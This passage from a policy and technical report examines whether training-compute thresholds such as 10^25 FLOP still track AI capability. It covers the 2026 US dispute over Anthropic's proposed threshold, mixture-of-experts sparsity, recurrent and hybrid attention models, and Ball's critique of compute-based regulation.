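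These questions are still hypothetical for frontier models, and no statute provides for them. Officials could settle most of them by following Lawrence's 1989 advice to write down the purpose of each definition. If the count is meant to estimate capability, the notional digital figure is the right one for analogue chips, and the dense count is the cautious choice for spiking chips. The Commission could say so in its next guidelines. In California, the question would probably go to the legislature or a court.

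### The dispute over 10²⁵ in Washington

The United States has had no federal threshold of this kind since Executive Order 14110 was revoked. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed one in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. The duties would apply to companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computation, and that a capability threshold might then make more sense.

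In October a confidential draft bill by Anthropic reached the press. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft's compute threshold of 10²⁵. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

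Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would fall most heavily on small firms and independent developers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he had already accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the charge that Anthropic wants rules which only Anthropic can easily follow.

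Sacks has a good case if the compute threshold is considered alone. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which is within reach of many start-ups, and Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold because it would cover too many models. But under the June framework, a start-up would also have to meet the revenue or spending test to be covered, and hardly any would. Anthropic had also welcomed SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies when it endorsed that law. The objection is therefore strong only if the October draft dropped or weakened the revenue or spending test, or if enough start-ups grow large enough to meet it, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

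The figure of 10²⁷ is also a doubtful guide to where the threshold should be. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so raising the threshold to 10²⁷, the level Sacks associates with the frontier, would exempt many of the most advanced models.

Three bills in Congress would attach greater consequences to such a definition. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold had to file a report. Under a licensing law, that developer would have to wait for permission to sell its product, so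 Congress would need to set the threshold higher than it could for an initial filter, or give harmless models a quick way out of the licensing process.

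## Sparse models: mixture of experts

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of them. Most leading open models now use this design, and putting their total parameter count into the formula overstates their training compute by a factor of ten to thirty. Even a correct count does not show whether 10²⁵ operations produce the same ability in a sparse model as in a dense one.

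### How routing works

In each layer of a transformer, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a sparse layer, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network, and a router chooses among them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built the first very large language models with such layers. For each token, the layer works in four steps:

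1. The router compares the list of numbers that represents the token with a stored list for each expert, which gives every expert a score.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The chosen experts process the token, while the others stay idle.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by their scores.

The next layer has its own router, which selects from that layer's own experts. During training, the backward pass also runs only through the selected experts, so idle experts require no arithmetic in either the forward or the backward pass.

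Shazeer and colleagues found that a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more tokens. DeepSeek (2024) prevents this in its V3 model by lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after every training step.

A sparse model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight experts out of 256, and one further expert processes every token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 44 million parameters for each expert and 11.5 billion for the whole layer, of which about 585 million, including those in attention, are active for any one token. The nine active experts together are exactly as large as the feed-forward network in each of the model's first three layers,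 which are dense. A sparse layer therefore does almost the same amount of arithmetic as a dense one while storing about 20 times as many parameters. The whole model has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give very different results:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

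6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first is a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵, and the second is six times the threshold.

DeepSeek's hardware records show that the lower count is right. The company reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second if the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and about 6,200 trillion if it took 6.0 × 10²⁵. An H800 is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for most of the work. The higher count would therefore require every chip to run at about three times its maximum speed throughout training.

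The active count is also close to an itemized count at every level of sparsity, according to *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The router must score every expert, including those that go unused, but this adds less than 1% to the arithmetic in one of DeepSeek-V3's sparse layers, using the compute per router parameter that the study assumes.

A hardware count that assumes a utilization rate is less reliable here. The 343 trillion operations per second are only 17% of the H800's rated 8-bit speed. At the 50% utilization that the European Commission assumes in its examples, the chip-hours for all stages of training would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times the architectural count and just below the threshold.

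### What a sparse operation buys

Shazeer and colleagues found early evidence that extra parameters can improve a model even if most are idle at any given time. They kept the arithmetic at about 8 million multiply-and-adds per word and increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, with four working at a time. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the smallest. However, these were recurrent networks and very small by current standards.

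Abnar and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers, using training budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and leaving up to 98% of the experts idle. At every budget, sparser models had lower loss, as long as their total size could grow. The extra parameters let the model store more, and the smaller active part leaves compute for more training tokens.

Neither result directly shows how much compute a developer saves. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, measures this. It defines efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 7 means the sparse model needs one-seventh of the compute.

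The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts, so that between 0.8% and 100% of the experts were active. Leverage rose steadily as the active share fell. Smaller experts also helped up to a point, after which they made the model worse. With the logarithm bases that reproduce the team's own prediction, their fitted formula is:

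leverage = 1 / (A + 0.0163)ˣ

x = 0.0761 log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂G − 0.0167 (log₂G)²

A is the share of experts that are active, C is the training compute, and G is twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. For a model with 3.1% of its experts active, a G of 12 and 10²² FLOP of training compute, x is 0.65 and the leverage is about 7.2.

To test the prediction, the team trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense one. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The sparse model averaged slightly higher on a large set of benchmarks, at 45.5 against 44.0.

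The comparison looks fair. The team trained the dense model on about three times as much text as its formulas recommend, and the sparse model on about four times as much. It also chose the training settings separately for each type of model. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, found that dense and very sparse models work best with different learning rates and batch sizes, so using the same settings for both can handicap either one.

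Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the Ling team's dense model scored 48.0 and the sparse one 35.7. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted most abilities equally well at any sparsity, but denser models were better at reading comprehension at the same loss. They suspect that such tasks depend on how much computation a model does per token. They also report that sparse models gain more from writing out their reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The factor of seven may therefore overstate the gain in reasoning and understate the gain in recalling facts.

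### Whether the advantage grows with scale

The largest run in the Ling team's test used about 1/270 of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the effect on the legal thresholds depends on whether the advantage grows, holds or shrinks with scale. Researchers disagree about this.

Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that sparse models are more efficient only up to a certain size, but they trained every model on the same amount of data. Tian and colleagues point out that sparse models need more training tokens than dense ones, so the large sparse models were probably undertrained. When Tian and colleagues increased the data along with the compute budget, the advantage of sparse models grew. In their formula, it rises by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute for the 3.1% design. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also found that the savings grow with model size, using more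 than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters.

Two other results suggest that the advantage is constant across scales. Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change in the benefit of sparsity between their smallest and largest compute budgets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. If only the constants change, the saving tends to stay the same at every scale.

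*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), the newest of these experimental studies, covers models with up to 79 billion total parameters. The three Amazon researchers again found that loss keeps falling as models become sparser, up to about 98% idle parameters, the limit of their data. But their fitted formula includes a minimum loss that more parameters and training data cannot reduce, and this minimum is higher for sparser models. This implies that the advantage of sparsity eventually shrinks.

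Solving the Amazon formula gives a model with 95% of its parameters idle a compute advantage over one with 50% idle of about 4.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.3 times at 10²². For a similar pair of models, the Ling formula gives 2.5 and 3.4. The two formulas agree closely at 10²² FLOP, near the top of the range that either team tested, but above that the advantage keeps shrinking under the Amazon formula and growing under the Ling formula. The Amazon team also warns that its data do not reliably determine the coefficients behind the minimum loss. The safest conclusion is that sparsity reduces the compute needed by a factor of several at 10²² FLOP, and that nobody has published a controlled comparison near 10²⁵.

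### Memory, communication and data

Sparse models save only arithmetic, and they need more of other resources, such as memory. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1,250 gigabytes. That would fill 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while its active parameters alone would fit on one.

Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts when the finished model has to fit into a given amount of memory. For a single 80-gigabyte chip, the best number is 16 experts per layer at a training budget of 10²² FLOP and eight at 10²³, while at 10²⁴ a dense model is best. When the total size cannot grow, a developer with more compute does better to use every parameter on every token. With eight such chips, the best number at 10²⁴ is 16. Memory therefore limits sparsity much more in models that have to run on small machines than in those that companies serve from data centres.

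Communication is a problem during training as well. The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek found that, without special measures, its chips would spend about as much time on communication as on arithmetic. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and managed to overlap communication with arithmetic, despite the reduced bandwidth of the H800's links.

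Sarkar and colleagues estimated how much time this adds on a cluster of 512 chips. Their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their least sparse one. When they fixed the number of chips and days instead of the number of operations, the best model was no longer the sparsest. A compute threshold counts only operations, so it reflects the full saving in arithmetic but not the added time.

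Data may be the tightest limit on the benefit of sparsity. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best dense model for 10²² FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and needs 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts for the same compute has 12.2 billion active parameters and needs 137 billion tokens, about 50% more. A developer that is running out of good text therefore cannot get the full benefit of sparsity, and the largest training runs are the most likely to run out.

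### What 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ now stand for

Despite these drawbacks, developers have kept making their models sparser. Mixtral, an early open model, used two of the eight experts in each layer. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, describes the later move to hundreds of small experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, finds that the best active share falls as models grow. The table shows some prominent open models, including Trinity Large from the *UberWeb* comparison. The last column gives the factor by which a count based on total parameters would overstate training compute.

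| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 32 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 | 13 | 3.3% | 31 |

A model with the dimensions of Kimi K2 would need 51 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A dense model of the same total size would reach it after 1.6 trillion tokens.

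DeepSeek-V3 falls below the AI Act's compute threshold, although DeepSeek reports that its base model was the strongest open model at its release in December 2024, ahead of Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Training Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of that, so the presumption does not apply to it.

Sparsity could account for most of that difference. For DeepSeek-V3's design and budget, the Ling formula gives a leverage of about 12, making its training equivalent to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a dense model, almost exactly Llama's figure. The match is partly luck, since the calculation extends the formula to a budget about 10,000 times larger than those the team fitted it to. DeepSeek also used different data and a different training objective from Llama's, and had several more months to learn from others.

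With the better-tested factor of seven, a sparse model needs only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a dense model trained with 10²⁵, and about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to match one trained with 10²⁶. So if legislators chose 10²⁶ with dense models in mind, developers can now reach the ability legislators meant to regulate with about 1.4 times the European threshold of 10²⁵. However, some of the models legislators had in mind may already have been sparse, as the developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose their architecture.

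Further shifts from sparsity should be smaller. At 10²² FLOP, the Ling formula gives a leverage of about 11 with 0.8% of the experts active, the lowest share the team tested. At that budget, leverage stays below 15 however many idle experts a developer adds. Differences in sparsity among today's models also have a modest effect. Qwen3 uses 8 of 128 experts and Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384, a difference that changes leverage by less than a factor of two. A regulator could therefore allow for sparsity by lowering the threshold once, by a factor of perhaps five to ten. The lower threshold would treat most current models fairly evenly, but it would also cover much less capable dense models, whose developers would then have to show that those models are harmless.

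## Recurrent and hybrid models

Recurrent and hybrid models save arithmetic in attention, the part of a transformer that the 6ND formula leaves out, whereas mixture-of-experts models save it in the feed-forward networks. The saving in counted operations has usually been small, because developers do most of their training on fairly short texts. But a new architecture can also learn more from each operation. This gain was large when the field moved from older recurrent networks to transformers around 2017, and it seems to have grown with scale.

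### What attention costs

In an attention layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and uses them to average the earlier tokens' values. The hundred-thousandth token in a text therefore needs about a hundred thousand comparisons, a hundred times as many as the thousandth.

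Each comparison takes 2 operations per unit of the model's width, and the averaging takes another 2. A token has half of the text before it on average, so the forward pass costs about 2 × context × width operations per layer, where context is the length of the text in tokens. The backward pass costs twice that. Adding attention to the usual estimate gives:

training compute per token ≈ 6N + 6 × layers × context × width

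N is the number of active parameters. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the first term is 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP at any text length. The second term grows with the context:

| Context (tokens) | Attention (FLOP per token) | Attention's share of the total | Most that a hybrid with attention in one layer in four can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 7% | 5% |
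| 32,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 23% | 17% |
| 128,000 | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 55% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 90% | 68% |

These figures leave out comparisons with later tokens, which the model must ignore. Some software computes them anyway and discards the results, and the rule of thumb in *How To Scale Your Model* includes them. Counting them doubles the attention term and raises its share at 128,000 tokens from 55% to 71%. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would have to choose one convention.

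The effect on a whole training run is much smaller than the effect shown in the lower rows. If 95% of the 70-billion-parameter model's training tokens come from texts of 8,000 tokens and 5% from texts of 128,000, roughly the mixture Meta used for Llama 3.1, attention accounts for 12% of the total compute. Removing all of it would lower the count by at most 12%, well within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

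Attention takes a larger share of the arithmetic in sparse models, because they have few active parameters and so do less of the arithmetic that depends on parameter count. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on that model's technical report, Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2 only 64 attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, because doubling them would have added 83% to the arithmetic of running the model at 128,000 tokens. That implies attention accounts for about 83% of K2's arithmetic at that length. If developers shift more of their training to reinforcement learning with very long answers, the choice between attention and recurrence will have a larger effect on the compute count.

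### A state of fixed size

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after every token. The best-known design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997 and dominated language processing until transformers replaced it. Each LSTM state depends on the previous one in a way that forces chips to process the tokens one at a time, which wastes most of their capacity. By contrast, a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

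Newer recurrent layers use a simpler update that chips can reorganise into large parallel blocks. The most basic version is linear attention, in which the state is a matrix:

new state = old state + value × key

output = new state × query

The layer stores a value in the matrix by multiplying it by its key, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves the value approximately. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network.

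If a model only adds to the state, old and new values blur together. Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets the state decay at a rate that depends on the current token. RWKV, from an open-source project, and xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, also learn what to keep. Gated DeltaNet adds a correction step, which looks up the value already stored under the new token's key and writes only the difference between that value and the new one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot AI's version, gives each row of the state its own decay rate. During that model's development, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

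*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a standard attention layer in its 7-billion-parameter design needs 512 megabytes of memory to store the keys and values for a text of 32,000 tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte, regardless of the text's length.

The operations in recurrent layers are also easy to count. The state in that layer has about 550,000 numbers, and updating and reading it takes roughly nine operations per number, which adds around 1% to the model's other arithmetic. The model still uses each parameter once per token, so 6ND is a better estimate for these models than for transformers. Epoch AI's caution about recurrent models therefore matters little here.

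The drawback of a recurrent model is that its fixed-size state cannot hold everything in a long text. Merrill and colleagues showed this by training small models on artificial tasks. The purely recurrent network was right 68% of the time when looking up one entry in a list of 128 bits, while the transformer was almost always right. The recurrent network was nearly perfect at following a value through a long series of changes, a task the transformer failed. A hybrid, which mixes the two kinds of layer, did well on both tasks and on a third that combined them.

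### Hybrids in use

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The proportion of full-attention layers hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but recall improved as that proportion increased. The study recommends three to six linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, and several developers have settled on three.

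| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Recurrent or linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | 2025 | 456 | 45.9 | Linear attention |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 2025 | 80 | 3 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 48 | 3 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 2026 | 120 | 12 | Mamba |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 2026 | 550 | 55 | Mamba |
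| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | Kimi Delta Attention |

All of these are also mixture-of-experts models. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained the smaller of its two models on 25 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report gives speed as a main benefit, with the model producing up to 2.2 times as much text per second as OpenAI's similarly sized GPT-OSS-120B. Nvidia extended the design to 550 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and kept the combination of Mamba and attention in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026).

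Kimi K3 is the largest model in the table. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. By the formula above, this lowers the operation count by around 5% on texts of 8,000 tokens and by about two-thirds on texts of a million, the longest K3 accepts. According to the research notes *Kimi K3*, the length of the training texts rose from 8,000 to a million tokens in four stages, so the overall saving depends on how long each stage lasted. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over K2. That figure also reflects greater sparsity, better data and a better training recipe, so it is an upper limit on the new attention's contribution only if none of the other changes reduced efficiency.

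A developer can also convert a finished transformer into a hybrid, as described in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). If the original developer does this, the operations used in the conversion add to the model's total. If another company converts an open model, the European one-third rule for modified models applies.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax moved away from hybrid models. MiniMax (2025) presented M1 as a hybrid that greatly reduced computation while preserving quality, but the company's next model, M2, used full attention in every layer. In October 2025 MiniMax explained that efficient attention was still some way from definitively beating full attention in an industrial system.

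Quality was part of the reason. While developing M2, the team tested hybrids with linear attention or with sliding windows, which limit how far back a layer can attend. At larger scale, both kinds were markedly worse at multi-hop reasoning (connecting clues from different parts of a long document), according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

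The other reasons concerned the software that runs the models. LMSYS (2025) lists three problems from MiniMax's report:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so storing the state in short numbers, as developers do with keys and values to save memory, can damage the output.
- Chat services save their work on the opening of a conversation and reuse it. Keys and values can be reused up to any token, but a recurrent state is useful only at the exact point where the system saved it.
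- In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. If it rejects some, a recurrent model has to go back to an earlier state.

These obstacles have proved partly temporary. For K3, Moonshot AI wrote software that reuses saved work with Kimi Delta Attention and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a post by a developer of hybrid models, says many readers misread MiniMax's statement as a verdict against efficient attention in general. MiniMax said it was still working on the problem, and VentureBeat reports that MiniMax's M3 uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

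As with sparse models, a loss comparison could have missed the hybrids' weaker reasoning. MiniMax accepted a higher operation count to avoid this weakness. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the company trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens.

### Comparisons at equal compute

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of a purely recurrent design with transformers. The team trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models on the same data and with the same training recipe. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The team counted attention explicitly because the 6ND approximation would have hidden the main difference between the two designs. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget.

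Beck and colleagues link this advantage to xLSTM's need for fewer operations. Using fewer operations on attention lets a developer train a larger model with the same total, and the best models of either type had about the same loss when they were the same size. This part of the advantage should shrink as models grow, because attention takes a smaller share of the operations in wider transformers. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the length in most of the study's runs, that share falls from about a quarter at a width of 2,048 to about 7% at a width of 8,192. The study measured only loss, so it did not test whether xLSTM's weaker recall affected practical tasks. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

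Merrill and colleagues provide the best evidence on hybrids. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens. Merrill's team trained a hybrid of nearly the same size on similar data, replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Training each model took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, one-fortieth of the European threshold.

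The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer, so it was about 1.5 times as efficient on the first measure and twice as efficient on the second. Reduced arithmetic explains little of this gain, because the layers that the team replaced used sliding windows and so already needed little arithmetic. After further training on selected data, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer in every broad category of the team's tests, but very slightly lower on two held-out tests of coding and mathematics. On a test of recall in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored up to 85.0, compared with the transformer's 70.9.

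The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team changed a few training settings along with the architecture. It therefore also trained transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion parameters under identical conditions and fitted a scaling law to each type:

loss = E + A / parametersᵅ + B / tokensᵝ

Here E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as parameters and data increase, while A and B set the starting level. The exponents did not differ significantly between architectures. With both fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a clear difference. All else equal, the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss at any scale ((94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8).

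A regulator could correct for a constant saving like this. But in the team's full fit, where every coefficient could vary, the saving grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The fit is quite uncertain. At 10²² FLOP, it predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with sparse models. In its main chart, a model with full attention scored 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9 and a hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention scored 51.0. The gap between the two hybrids is larger than the gap between the full-attention model and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which suggests that the design of the recurrent layer matters at least as much as having one.

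### From LSTMs to transformers

The move from LSTMs to transformers is a better test of what a change of architecture can do, because its results are known. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) repeated the move on a small scale by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

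Loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell as a power law with compute for both models, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one.

The widening gap follows from the exponents. If an LSTM uses C operations, the factor by which a transformer can undercut it is proportional to

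C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, close to the factor of 60 in an earlier study. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, moving from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The later correction to the balance of parameters and data adds a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360.

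Most other changes had little effect on the exponent, which fell from 0.093 to 0.089 when the team removed the main improvements to transformers since 2017, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed for training by a roughly constant factor of less than ten.

A regulator can account for a constant gain by lowering the threshold once. If the gain grows with scale, thresholds for larger models need bigger corrections, a correction measured in small experiments will be too small, and any correction will become outdated as training runs grow. If a regulator had applied the factor of 29 found in the laboratory, the lowered threshold would still have been 12 times too high at the scale of 2023.

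The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times beyond the data. Even if the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP are held fixed, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the true difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller. The LSTMs also had a single layer and a pre-2017 design, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size because the gap was already widening within the tested range.

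The poor exponent is also a property of the old LSTM design, not of recurrent models in general. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, outperformed transformers at compute budgets up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. A law with separate thresholds for transformers and recurrent models would have put the old LSTM and xLSTM under the same threshold, although they differ greatly in how well they use compute.

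Regulators would also get little warning of the next such change. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a machine with eight chips. The European threshold is 250,000 times higher. The paper also estimates that about half of 36 innovations used in two leading open models could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Confirming that an idea works at scale usually takes much more compute. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that an architecture whose advantage grows with compute may look unremarkable, or even worse than existing ones, in the small experiments where researchers first try it.

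### Ball's argument about Mamba

In spring 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that changes like these make compute thresholds unworkable. Companies generally want to grow, so a bank, for example, has some reason not to stay below a threshold based on size. But compute is a cost, so every AI developer already wants to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball cited new architectures, "especially state space models such as Mamba", among the improvements that were already reducing the compute developers needed.

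In Ball's view, governments can then either raise the threshold as the frontier advances, which leaves out smaller companies that soon reach the same abilities, or leave it unchanged, so that it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball preferred to stop using compute to trigger regulation, except perhaps for some reporting at the frontier, and to rely on existing law, technical standards and safety testing.

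The evidence on Mamba since then is much weaker than the argument requires. Nvidia uses Mamba layers in its largest open models, but always together with attention. The best controlled comparison of a hybrid, which used Gated DeltaNet, found a gain of 1.5 to 2 times, while the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A gain of that size would let some models fall below a threshold, but a regulator could allow for it by halving the threshold.

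Ball's point about incentives is only partly right for these models. Developers want to save compute, but the savings they emphasise for hybrids come mainly from running the models, which need less memory and work faster. Their published reasons don't suggest that they chose the design to stay below a legal threshold. MiniMax was willing to use a design that needs more computation when the less demanding one reasoned less well.

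The argument is stronger when it depends not on Mamba but on several modest gains that combine into a large one. If a hybrid needs half the compute and sparsity reduces it by another factor of seven, a sparse hybrid trained with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP could match a dense transformer trained with 10²⁵. This assumes that the gains multiply, and often they don't. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes gave only 7.9.

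The replacement of LSTMs by transformers is the best historical support for Ball's argument, although the article does not discuss it. If regulators had set a compute threshold for LSTMs, transformers of the same ability would have fallen below it by a factor of tens at first and probably hundreds later. No recurrent or hybrid model has yet shown a comparable advantage over transformers. To detect such an advantage early, researchers would have to compare the architectures at several compute budgets across a wide range, because a comparison at one budget cannot show whether the gap grows with compute.

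## Looped models and computation moved to run time

A looped model runs each token through the same block of layers several times before it makes a prediction. Because every pass uses the same parameters, the number of parameters no longer determines how many operations the model performs on a token. The 6ND formula therefore underestimates the training compute of a looped model, whereas it overestimates that of a sparse model if N includes all the parameters. Some looped models can also make more passes at run time than they typically made in training, and no compute threshold includes that extra computation.

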